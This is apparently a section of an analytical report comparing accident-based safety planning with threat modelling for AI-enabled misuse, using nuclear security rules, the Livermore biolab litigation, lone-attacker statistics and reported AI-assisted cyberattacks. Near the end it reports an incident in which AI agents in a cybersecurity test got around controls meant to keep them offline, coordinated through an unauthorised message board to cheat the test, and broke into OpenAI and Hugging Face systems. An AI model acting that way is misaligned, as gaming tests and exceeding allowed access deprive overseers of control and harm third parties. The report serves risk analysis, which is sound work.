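A threat model also needs upkeep, because it protects a plant only if someone pays to prepare for the attacker it describes and checks the result. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in early April 2026 that it would phase out its own programme of mock attacks. In June the commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader performance goals. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and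 $1.01 billion over 30 years, and it says that plants would remain protected against credible threats. Lyman believes that the changes return security oversight to its level before September 2001.

### What an AI misuse model contains

Researchers have begun to write comparable models for AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces how an AI system could lead to mass harm through six kinds of risk. Two of them, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, involve deliberate misuse. Chin's worked example of CBRN misuse is biological.

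| Part of the pathway | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI tool with biological design capabilities | An AI model that can help carry out cyberattacks |
| Event | Someone releases a biological agent | Someone carries out an attack |
| Consequence | Mass injury and death | Damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or international conflict |
| Measures early in the pathway | Reduce the tool's dangerous capabilities | Reduce the model's dangerous capabilities |
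| Measures later in the pathway | Make a pandemic less likely or less severe | Strengthen cyber defences and limit the damage from an attack |

In the biological case, the hazard leads to the event after a developer builds and releases the tool and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release an agent. Each step gives someone a chance to intervene. Chin also lists measures suited to intentional harm, including checking customers' identities, detecting and disrupting misuse, and strengthening security around the model. An engineer studying accidental leaks would have no reason to think of these measures, because nobody is trying to cause the leak.

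The pathway still has much in common with an accident analysis. Chin borrows the sequence of hazard, event and consequence from safety engineering and treats a model's capabilities as the hazard because they can serve good or bad ends. A safety engineer could reasonably say that this is her existing method with a new hazard added to the list. A security analyst could answer that nobody would have identified the events between the hazard and the consequence without first imagining a person who wanted to cause that consequence.

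Chin's model describes the attacker in less detail than the design basis threat does. It refers to a malicious actor without stating his skills, money, equipment or number of helpers. This is partly deliberate, as some AI risks have no attacker, and Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" for that reason. When one person acts alone, though, the outcome depends mostly on these details, because an AI system may help with some steps and not others. At the waterworks, good technical advice could help a stranger understand the equipment but not get through the locked gate. A disgruntled employee already has a key and may know the equipment better than the AI system does.

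The model also includes no probabilities or severities for its pathways. A planner could use it to find places to intervene, but not to calculate expected harm or decide how many hospital beds a town needs.

### The reply: too many models, and the wrong ones

Safety engineers can reasonably reply that the number of threat models grows quickly. An analyst who distinguishes five kinds of attacker, six kinds of target, four methods and three levels of AI help has 360 combinations, and needs more whenever a developer releases a more capable system. An accident list can also grow without end, but engineers shorten it with a frequency threshold, which the analyst has just argued they can't safely do for attacks.

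Work on AI risk faces a related problem. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) points out that anyone can divide a source of harm as finely as they like, for instance by separating disinformation spread on Monday from disinformation spread on Tuesday. He concludes that analysts should divide harms in natural and useful ways. This is sensible, but it leaves the choice of categories to judgement.

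The engineers' second complaint is that threat models miss what happens in practice. According to Lyman, nuclear security before September 2001 focused mainly on vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults, and hijacked airliners were unforeseen. The Congressional Research Service reports that the designers of today's reactors had not analysed attacks by large, fuel-laden airliners either, so accident analysis did no better on this point. But a plan for a large radiation release would have helped somewhat whatever hit the plant. Chin concedes that each published pathway represents only one scenario and that other plausible ones may be missing.

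An approach like the design basis threat could keep the number of threat models down. The design basis threat describes a small set of attackers by what they can do, and each plant works out how such people might attack it. Guards who can stop a well-armed group at several entrances don't need a separate plan for each group's motives or source of advice. This works only if the attackers' assumed abilities are set high enough, and the commission has set them partly by what a private guard force can reasonably handle. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say the result falls short of the greatest threat that intelligence agencies consider credible.

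The engineer's complaint about numbers therefore applies more strongly to models of particular plots than to models of ability. A new AI system needs a new threat model only if it changes an attacker's abilities enough to alter a decision, for example by letting one person do work that used to take a team or reach many sites at once. The waterworks might manage with two models, one of an employee with a key and one of an outsider with expert advice, and revise the second as the advice improves.

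## The Livermore laboratory dispute: three ways to bound a deliberate release

Both the engineer's argument and the analyst's objections came up in a lawsuit over a biology laboratory in California. In December 2002 the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the US Department of Energy, approved a 1,500-square-foot building at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for research on dangerous microbes. It would be a biosafety level 3 laboratory, the second highest of four levels, which covers organisms that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease if untreated. A local campaign group, Tri-Valley CAREs, sued to make the department study the risks more thoroughly, and the dispute lasted until 2012.

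The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects before going ahead, but it doesn't require them to choose the safest option. If an agency expects no significant effects, it can write a short environmental assessment. Otherwise, it must write a much longer environmental impact statement. At Livermore, the two sides disagreed about whether the short assessment was enough.

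### The 2002 assessment and the 2006 ruling

For its 2002 assessment, the department borrowed a maximum credible event from the US Army. In this scenario, a worker fills six centrifuge tubes with a litre of liquid containing a hardy and highly infectious bacterium. He leaves out the seals and doesn't tighten the caps, so all six tubes leak as the machine spins, releasing almost 10 billion infectious doses into the air. The ventilation system draws the air through filters and out of a stack on the roof. The Army had concluded that public exposure was extremely unlikely. The department judged the risk at Livermore even lower, because the laboratory had better filters and stronger winds and was half a mile from the nearest public area.

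The assessment didn't consider attacks. Tri-Valley CAREs sued in 2003, lost in the district court and appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In June 2006, before deciding the Livermore appeal, that court ruled in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the commission should have considered an attack on a planned store for used nuclear fuel at Diablo Canyon, California. According to *Circuit-Splitting the Atom* (Lighty, 2014), the judges decided that an attack was not too "remote and highly speculative" for the Act to require an agency to consider it.

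The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to Livermore in October 2006. It upheld the rest of the assessment, including the centrifuge model, but told the department to consider whether the threat of terrorism required a full impact statement. The court let the department choose the method.

### The "truly bounding" test

Six weeks later the Department of Energy sent its staff a memo, *Need to Consider Intentional Destructive Acts in NEPA Documents* (2006). The department told them to address sabotage and terrorism in every assessment, nuclear or not, and to ask whether the accident scenarios were "truly bounding" of deliberate acts.

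The department expected accident scenarios to be enough in many, perhaps most, cases where the accident and the attack involved similar physical events or forces, such as fires, explosions, punctures or aircraft crashes. It warned that they might not be enough for sites holding special nuclear material, such as plutonium. It also planned to recommend a more detailed threat analysis for any site with a large amount of dangerous material, and a simpler one for places such as office complexes.

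The test is practical because engineers already know how to compare forces. An aircraft of a given size and speed does the same damage to the waterworks tank whether the pilot has lost control or is aiming at it. But similar forces don't guarantee a similar release, because an attacker may also disable barriers that would work in an accident. The test also doesn't cover theft, since no accident resembles someone taking a sample away and releasing it elsewhere.

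### A direct attack

The Department of Energy published its *Final Revised Environmental Assessment* in 2008, when the building was complete but no level-3 work had begun. The department considered three kinds of attack: a direct attack on the building, theft by an outsider and theft by an insider. It said that nobody could calculate the probability of such acts, so it began by assuming that one would happen.

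The department argued that a direct attack, such as a vehicle bomb or a deliberate plane crash, would cause a release no worse than the centrifuge leak, because the laboratory would normally have only small quantities of microbes in use. It also argued that fire, spilled disinfectant, sunlight and drying would kill many of the microbes that escaped, and that doctors could treat people who had been near the building.

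Parts of this bound also work well for a deliberate release. The department considered the accident model extremely pessimistic because it required many independent mistakes to happen at once. A saboteur could cause all of those failures on purpose, but the model already includes them. The Army had also assumed nearly still air, in which a cloud stays concentrated, so an attacker would gain little by waiting for a calm day.

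The weakness is in the filters. In the accident, contaminated air leaves through the ventilation system, but an attack that broke open the building could let it out unfiltered. The Army's model assumed that the filters caught 95 percent of the microbes. Livermore had two sets in series, each rated to catch at least 99.97 percent. If the two sets work independently, the shares that escape are:

| Condition of the filters | Share of airborne microbes that escapes |
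|---|---|
| Both Livermore sets work as rated | at most 0.000009% |
| Army's assumption | 5% |
| Air bypasses the filters | 100% |

The same leak in a broken building could therefore release 20 times as many microbes as the Army assumed. This might still be harmless half a mile away, because the model predicted less than 0.01 infectious doses per litre of air 38 metres from the stack. Twenty times that is less than 0.2, and the concentration would fall further with distance. But the department didn't make this calculation in its discussion of attacks. The accident put only a small part of the litre into the air, and an explosion might disperse a different share. To set a physical limit, the department would have had to assume that the whole litre became airborne and bypassed the filters.

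The department also said that a direct attack would do no more harm than the catastrophic accidents it had already evaluated. Yet the catastrophic accident most like such an attack, a loss of containment, "was not analyzed further". The department had found no record of a disaster releasing infectious material from a microbiology laboratory, and it cited the Army's view that such an event was too unlikely to be reasonably foreseeable. The centrifuge leak was therefore the worst case only after the department had excluded the loss of containment as too rare, and that bound doesn't hold against an attacker, who could cause a rare event deliberately.

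Tri-Valley CAREs argued that a centrifuge accident couldn't represent an attack. It asked the district court to consider a report on the subject by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, but the court refused because the group had omitted a required procedural statement. In the final appeal, *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. DOE* (Smith, 2012) upheld that decision and added that the report, finished nearly two years after the lawsuit began, had come too late. The judges therefore rejected the challenge to the centrifuge model without weighing the council's criticisms.

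The group also complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done more analysis when it reconsidered Diablo Canyon. Smith answered that the Department of Energy had written a separate threat assessment for the laboratory. According to the department, that assessment used the department's design basis threat to look for weaknesses in the building and its operations. The court therefore upheld the accident bound partly because the department had also prepared a threat assessment.

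### Theft by an outsider

A thief would carry the microbes past the filters and across the half-mile buffer, so the centrifuge model couldn't bound the harm from theft. The department argued instead that the new laboratory would make little difference. More than 1,350 other level-3 laboratories already operated in the United States, most of them with lighter security, and many of the organisms also occur in nature.

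If this argument about marginal risk is right, the laboratory adds little to the chance that someone obtains a dangerous organism. But the argument gives no upper limit on how many people might fall ill, and the department accepted that a release of stolen material could be as bad as a release of the same organism from any other source.

The figure of 1,350 overstates the number of comparable laboratories. The department reported that just over 250 of the 1,350 routinely handled agents in the most dangerous category, and Livermore might keep some of the same agents. Adding one laboratory to 250 is an increase of about 0.4 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for 1,350. Both increases are small, so the argument still holds as long as the new laboratory is no more useful to a thief than the others.

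A harder problem is that every laboratory can make the same argument. Suppose that each one has a one-in-10,000 chance of a theft in a given year. One new laboratory adds almost nothing to the national risk, but the chance of at least one theft among 1,350 independent laboratories is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,350, or about 13 percent per year.

A local official deciding about one building can reasonably focus on the small addition, but someone responsible for the whole country also has to consider the 13 percent.

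Tri-Valley CAREs objected that the department should have studied the risk to Livermore itself instead of comparing laboratories across the country. Smith replied that an agency may choose a national comparison when it suits the problem, and that nothing in the record made Livermore more attractive to thieves than other laboratories. The group also complained that the department hadn't disclosed information about "restricted" experiments at the laboratory. The court didn't decide this point because the group hadn't properly raised it on appeal. If an experiment produced an organism that other laboratories didn't have, the national comparison wouldn't cover it.

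The department had described Livermore as one of the most secure facilities in the nation, citing a 2004 review that gave the guards the highest possible rating. In 2008 its inspectors staged a mock attack on the part of the site that stored nuclear material and gave the guards the lowest rating. The department decided the result didn't change its conclusions about the biology laboratory, and Smith deferred to that judgement. A thief might still have found it easier to go elsewhere, but the department had less reason to call Livermore's security exceptional.

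### Theft by an insider

The marginal argument is weaker for an employee, who may have access to only one laboratory. For employees, the department relied on restricted access. Fewer than ten people could reach the microbes, and all would undergo government background checks and continuing checks on their health, behaviour and reliability. An insider who stole the organism would still need the skill and equipment to grow it and prepare it for release, which had been difficult even for well-funded state programmes.

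The department conceded that theft by an insider "could have very serious consequences", and that people could imagine catastrophic ones. Its conclusion depended on the theft being improbable, even though it had earlier said that nobody could estimate the probability of deliberate acts.

Restricting access reduces the risk. If each person with access had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, a group of ten would make one attempt every 100,000 years on average. Over 30 years, the building's minimum planned life, the chance of an attempt would be about one in 3,300. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody outside the approved group can handle the material.

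An incident in 2005 made the last assumption less certain. The Department of Energy reports that a former employee packed thousands of vials of a dangerous agent for shipment from Livermore after her authorisation had lapsed. Some vials leaked inside their packaging and exposed five workers at one of the receiving laboratories, though none became ill. The other laboratory found that the shipment didn't match the inventory. The University of California, which managed Livermore at the time, paid $450,000 to settle the government's allegations. Although nothing was stolen, an unauthorised person had handled the agent and the record of the material was faulty.

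The court accepted the department's view that regular audits would quickly reveal the loss of any significant quantity. But the department had acknowledged that an insider could take a tiny sample and grow more from it. An annual inventory might not detect such a small loss for months, if at all.

Tri-Valley CAREs criticised the department for relying on judgement instead of empirical analysis and for disclosing too little about the 2005 incident. Smith rejected both complaints. The law required only a "convincing statement" of why the threat didn't call for a full impact statement, and the group knew enough about the incident to comment on it publicly.

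### What the court decided in 2012

In February 2012 the Ninth Circuit upheld the assessment and accepted all three arguments. The judges asked whether the department had taken a "hard look" at the effects of an attack. An agency fails that review if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. When experts disagree, the agency may rely on its own qualified experts, even if the judges find the other side more persuasive. Smith wrote that the court was not deciding whether the centrifuge model was the best method.

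The ruling is good authority that an agency may use an accident to bound the effects of an attack if it explains why. The court didn't test the engineering, so the ruling is weak evidence that the bound at Livermore was correct. If the waterworks engineer cited the case, the town would still need to know whether her accident model assumed that the barriers worked.

### The duty to study attacks after 2012

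Other courts would not have required the department to study an attack at all. Lighty explains that the Third Circuit decided the Oyster Creek case in 2009 partly on the ground that an attack on the reactor could happen only if a criminal acted and every government agency responsible for stopping him failed. He compares this with a bombing in a coffee shop, which the owner would not normally be held to have caused by opening for business. By his count, four federal appeals courts have excluded criminal or terrorist acts from environmental reviews, and only the Ninth Circuit has taken the opposite view.

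After the Ninth Circuit's 2006 rulings, the Department of Energy had adopted the court's rule nationwide, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had followed it only in that court's territory. Lighty, who worked for the commission, suggests several reasons for the difference, including geography. The territory contained 20 of the department's 73 major sites but only eight of the 114 major commission-licensed facilities. The Supreme Court had not settled the question when he wrote in 2014.

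The department has since moved closer to the Third Circuit's position. The Department of Energy's *Revision of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2025) moved most of its review procedures from binding regulations into non-binding guidance. The department cited *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that told courts to give agencies substantial deference in environmental reviews. Its latest *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026) tells staff to analyse only foreseeable effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the department's action. The Third Circuit applied that standard at Oyster Creek, and the Ninth Circuit declined to apply it to attacks.

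The Department of Energy's web page for the 2006 memo carries no notice of withdrawal, so staff can still consult it. But an official who wanted to leave attacks out of a review now has a stronger argument for doing so. The passages of *Seven County* that the department quotes concern the effects of separate building projects, so they don't clearly overturn the Ninth Circuit's rule on terrorism. A bound that assumes working filters also has the same weakness whether or not the law requires anyone to examine it.

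### The three arguments applied to AI

Analysts can apply all three Livermore arguments to a person who misuses an AI system, but each needs different evidence.

Whether the consequences can be bounded depends mainly on the target. The size of the waterworks tank limits them, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A stolen sample of microbes sets no such limit, because, as the Department of Energy itself explained, a thief could grow large quantities of an organism from a tiny sample, which isn't possible with used nuclear fuel. Malicious software is like the organism, because an attacker can copy it at almost no cost. An analyst can't bound either kind of harm by measuring what the attacker starts with.

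In debates about AI, the marginal-risk argument is that a system only repeats information already available in libraries or through a search engine. That can be a sound reason for one developer not to withhold an answer, because refusing would barely inconvenience an attacker who could find it elsewhere. But some attackers could find the information and still be unable to use it. At Livermore, the department compared laboratories with natural sources from the point of view of a "technically-competent terrorist", who could already collect and grow the organisms. An AI system might make the most difference to someone without that competence, by finding the relevant information, explaining it and correcting his mistakes. The useful comparison is therefore between what the same person can do with and without the system, which researchers try to measure in uplift studies.

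The choice of baseline also matters, as it did with the 1,350 laboratories. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but together the ten releases multiply the original chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing every new model with the same baseline, such as the tools available in a chosen year.

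A widely used model may also change the baseline by itself. One more laboratory with ten approved staff hardly affects how many people in the country can obtain a microbe, but an AI system with millions of users could give many people a new ability the day it is released.

The restricted-access argument changes most when ten people become millions. Using the same invented rate of one attempt per million people per year, and assuming that everyone with access can reach the dangerous capability, the expected numbers are:

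| People with access | Expected attempts per year | Attempts that get past safeguards stopping 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.01 |

If each of a developer's ten million AI users were as likely to attempt an attack as each of ten laboratory staff, the developer's safeguards would have to stop all but one in a million attempts to let through as few as the laboratory would with no safeguards. AI users may be more or less dangerous than laboratory staff, and most attempts would probably fail for reasons other than the safeguards. The laboratory can interview ten people and watch for changes in their behaviour. A developer can't do that for ten million people, but it can monitor how they use the system and may notice a suspicious series of requests.

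A failure in an AI system's safeguards can also spread. If someone found a way around them and published it, every user could try it until the developer fixed it, whereas if a guard at Livermore left a door unlocked, the other 1,350 laboratories would stay locked.

A developer could bring the number back down by giving only people it has checked access to its model's most dangerous capabilities. The Livermore argument would then apply more closely, though the developer would still have to protect the model from theft and the accounts from misuse. The argument fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer doesn't know who has copies and can't take them back.

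## How much harm one person can do, with and without AI

The safety engineer can disregard the attacker and his AI system only if no single person can do more harm than the plans already allow for. The security analyst doubts that anyone can show this. Individuals killed large numbers of people long before AI systems could advise them, and those cases give a first idea of how much harm one person can do.

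### The record of attacks by one person

In February 2003 an unemployed former taxi driver, partly paralysed by a stroke, used two milk cartons of flammable liquid to set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea. The fire killed 192 people. The table compares it with some of the deadliest attacks by other means, and with the anthrax letters of 2001.

| Attack | Means | People killed, not counting the attacker |
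|---|---|---|
| Daegu subway, 2003 | Arson | 192 |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | Airliner crashed by its co-pilot | 149 |
| Nice, 2016 | Lorry driven into a crowd | 86 |
| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | Bomb, then firearms | 77 |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Biological agent | 5 |

The true maximum may be slightly higher. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, which had 217 people on board, to a co-pilot's actions, but Egypt disputes this. The Nice attack is also not strictly a one-person case, because although the driver was alone in the lorry, a French court later convicted several of his associates.

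Technical knowledge contributed little to the four highest death tolls. In Daegu the seats and insulation burned fast, the stations had no sprinklers, and a second train stopped beside the burning one. The second train's driver took the master key when he fled, which cut power to the doors and trapped passengers inside. The Germanwings co-pilot was already trained and could lock the cockpit door. The attacker in Norway built a bomb that killed eight people, but the other 69 died in his shooting attack on Utøya. An AI adviser would probably have added little to most of these attacks.

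More than 1,300 firefighters and other emergency staff responded in Daegu, far more than a small town could send. One person can therefore cause a catastrophe without AI.

The anthrax letters required much more expertise and killed far fewer people. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who had both anthrax and the skill to handle it.

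The number of deaths is a poor measure of the harm done by the 2001 anthrax letters. Some postal buildings stayed closed for more than two years, and estimates of the total cost exceed $1 billion, or more than $200 million per death. A town plan that covered only casualties would have left out most of the harm.

Most lone attackers do much less damage than those in the table. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) classifies 58 lone attackers since September 2001 as seeking maximum damage, and 61 percent of their attacks killed someone. It classifies 37 others as symbolic attackers, 70 percent of whom did not injure or kill anyone.

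### Why the record sets no upper limit

The wider history of terrorism is a reason for planners not to assume that one person can kill at most about 200 people. That assumption would be similar to accident analysts' use of their worst remaining scenario as an outer limit. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) covers 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The largest killed about 500 people, apart from the September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749.

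Statisticians call a record like this heavy-tailed, meaning that events far above the average are rare but much more common than in familiar data such as people's heights. An earlier study, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), found that the average deadly attack killed about four people, so the largest killed more than 600 times as many. The study calculated that if Americans' heights followed the same kind of curve, about 10,000 of them would be as tall as a male giraffe.

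The simplest heavy-tailed curve is a power law. Clauset and Woodard fitted one to the attacks that killed at least ten people, and it implies that the share killing at least x people is roughly

(x/10)^−1.4.

By this formula, one in 25 of these attacks kills at least 100 people, one in 630 kills at least 1,000, and one in 16,000 kills at least 10,000. Attacks become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, but the formula never puts their probability at zero.

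The curve also makes the New York attack less surprising than it seemed. Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data, fitted the curve to the rest, and estimated that any one deadly attack had a 0.0027 percent chance of being at least as large. With 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that size was

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 30 percent.

Other curves give different answers. In 2007, Clauset and his colleagues rejected one alternative, the log-normal, which falls faster at the largest attack sizes. In a later test, Clauset and Woodard could not rule out either the log-normal or a third curve, the stretched exponential. Across all the versions they tried, the estimate ranged from 11 to 35 percent. None of these curves sets an upper limit on the size of an attack, and the data are not enough to tell which is right, because the curves differ most at sizes where there have been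 almost no attacks.

Harm is still limited by features of the target, such as the size of a tank or a crowd. A planner has to find these limits by studying the target, because a list of past attacks doesn't contain them. A power law fitted to attacks on small towns, for example, would eventually predict more deaths than any small town has residents.

The data also combine attacks by individuals and groups, which makes them less useful for judging what one person can do. The September 2001 attacks, for example, were carried out by nineteen hijackers. Clauset and Woodard cite evidence that the power-law pattern holds for terrorist organisations of different sizes, but that is weak evidence for applying the same curve to one person. They also assume that the process behind the attacks stays roughly the same over time, and they name technology as something that could change it. If AI removes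 some of the limits on people who work alone, their past attacks will be a poor guide to what they can do next.

### Five limits on a person working alone

The record for harm done by one person is no higher partly because someone acting alone runs short of knowledge, materials, labour and time, and risks being caught before finishing.

AI helps most directly by supplying knowledge a person lacks, which benefits an outsider to the waterworks more than an employee. The outsider would still have to recognise when the AI was wrong and adapt where the site differed from the description.

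Of the limits on how much harm one person can do, access to materials is the one AI loosens least. This limit is weaker for dangerous organisms, since an attacker can grow more from a tiny sample. It barely protects against attacks on computers, which need almost no materials.

How much AI reduces the need for helpers depends largely on whether the work is done on a computer. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, can write software, search documents and send messages. Someone who would have needed 20 people to test passwords may now need none. But agents can't carry equipment or climb a fence, so someone who can't lift a cylinder alone still needs another person.

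AI also saves time, but the slowest remaining task limits how much. Suppose an attack on the waterworks takes ten weeks, six for study and planning and four for gaining access to the site. If AI cuts the study and planning time by 90 percent, the attack still takes 4.6 weeks. If all ten weeks were computer work that AI cut by 90 percent, the attack would take one week.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build their method on this point in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, then looked for the bottlenecks in each, the stages that have traditionally taken attackers the most time, effort or skill. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes one of these stages quick or easy. By the same reasoning, a defender gains most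 by protecting a bottleneck that AI can't remove, such as the waterworks gate.

Using AI can raise or lower an attacker's risk of detection. An accomplice may lose his nerve or talk to the police, so an attacker who replaces accomplices with AI removes a common source of warnings. But if he uses a commercial AI service, the company running it can see his requests. It can't if he downloads a model and runs it on his own computer. In both cases, he may still have to buy materials or visit the site of the attack, and other people can notice.

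### Capability, throughput and novel risks

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can help attackers. Capability uplift improves their skills, so more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift lets them do more of what they could already do, and do it faster. Novel risks come from autonomous systems that make new kinds of attack possible.

Researchers tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11. They concluded that AI then mainly gave attackers speed and scale. The score dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current models. Distinguishing speed and scale from other kinds of uplift is still useful, because they change different parts of a risk estimate.

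Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, separate those parts. They estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success does. Multiplying the four gives expected harm. They first estimate each number without AI, so that they can see what AI adds. The figures below are invented:

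| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts by each per year | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $180 million |

None of the four numbers in the table has more than tripled, but the expected damage is 18 times as high. The average successful attack does only 50% more damage, so an emergency plan built for a single attack might need little change. Preventing attacks, however, might require much more funding.

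The separation isn't complete, because more attacks mean more chances of a very large one. If the power law above held and AI made attacks ten times as common without making anyone more skilled, the largest attack in a given period would typically be about five times as deadly (10^(1/1.4) ≈ 5.2). The extra attackers might be less competent than the existing ones, which would reduce the effect.

When one person makes all the attempts, throughput also matters because he can make them at the same time. Cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest how many targets one person can reach.

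### One operator and many targets

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, described a cybercriminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from many organisations in several countries and demand money for it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that his targets included government, health care and emergency services, and that he asked for between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one user could now operate like an entire criminal team.

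Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, reported at least 17 targets and called the attacker a gang, whereas Anthropic's report refers to one cybercriminal. Investigators who know someone only through an account may not be able to tell how many people use it, so the case is better evidence that such a campaign needs few people than that one person carried it out alone.

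Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter announcement of the same findings, mentions another criminal, who had only basic coding skills and sold AI-written ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This is a clear example of capability uplift, whereas the extortion campaign gained much of its reach from throughput.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a more detailed case. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, an average of about 15 a day. Amazon judged that the attacker was probably one person or a small group, with low to medium technical skill. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software, and built a set of tools that would normally suggest a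 well-funded team.

The attacker got in through weak passwords on login pages that anyone on the internet could reach. When he met better defences, he usually failed and moved on. The AI services gave him accurate commands, but he couldn't fix an attack that went wrong or adapt when a network differed from the plan. He also left his plans and his victims' data on an open server, which is how Amazon learned so much about him.

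Most of this supports the engineer's preference for ordinary defences. A waterworks with strong passwords and a second login check would probably have been safe from the attacker. But his campaign reached 55 countries in under six weeks, so it doesn't support a plan that assumes attacks come one at a time. Some of the 600 devices belonged to the same organisations, so there were fewer victims than devices. Amazon saw him steal login details and target backup systems, which often comes before a ransomware attack, but it did not report that he had shut anything down.

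An attacker's lack of skill may matter less as the tools improve. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found that high-risk attackers differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the rest.

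Anthropic's next general report on misuse, Anthropic (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases of attempted biological misuse and weapons development. Only one of these cases involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. This could be because those models have good safeguards or because attackers need time to adopt new tools. Either way, the cases mostly show what people attempted with less capable systems, so they don't establish a limit on what people could do with better ones.

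### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents working together against real targets had no malicious person behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was for internal research only.

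According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models acted without malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. They were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. The incident is therefore evidence about how much work agents can do together, but not about how many people would want them to do harm.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood summarised their findings (Greenblatt, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheating method that worked across the whole test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and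 files, and that a lead agent assigned jobs to the others.

If 700 agents worked for 24 hours, and an hour of each agent's work matched an hour of a skilled person's, they would do 16,800 hours of work. A person working eight hours a day, 240 days a year, would need almost nine years to do the same. The comparison is rough, since agents may duplicate one another's work or do in minutes what takes a person a day. It still shows how much agents could raise the limit on the computer work one person can get done.

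How the work is divided matters as much as the number of agents. Someone who recruits 700 accomplices has to organise them, and any of them could become an informer. At OpenAI no person organised the agents, which had instructions to work independently. This makes it harder to rely on Pinker's argument that large groups are easier to stop.

An individual couldn't easily repeat the incident. OpenAI supplied a model that the public couldn't use and the computing power to run tens of thousands of agents. A customer who ran hundreds of agents through a commercial service would face a large bill, usage limits and monitoring by the provider. How long these obstacles last depends on how quickly similar models become cheap or downloadable.

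### The worst cases and the existing plans

Whether existing plans cover the harm one person can do depends on the kind of harm. For a gas release at the waterworks, with or without AI, it depends on whether the town has planned for a full tank escaping in the worst weather.

A contagious pathogen is different because the attacker supplies only the first infections. In the simplest mathematical model of an epidemic, in which nobody is immune at the start and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

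z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

where R is the number of people that each early case infects. If R is 2, z is about 80 percent. The number of first cases doesn't appear in the equation, so as long as it is small, an outbreak that starts with 100 people ends up almost the same size as one that starts with ten. The larger start only saves time. With R at 2, it puts the outbreak about three rounds of infection ahead.

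Pandemic planners already assume very large death tolls. In 2005, the US Department of Health and Human Services' plan for pandemic influenza assumed that a severe pandemic would kill about 1.9 million Americans, roughly 0.6 percent of the population at the time. In the simple model, a disease with an R of 2 would kill about as many if it killed one in every 130 people it infected. The engineer can fairly say that a deliberate outbreak of that severity is within the planning range, although planners who assume a given toll may still be unable to cope with it.

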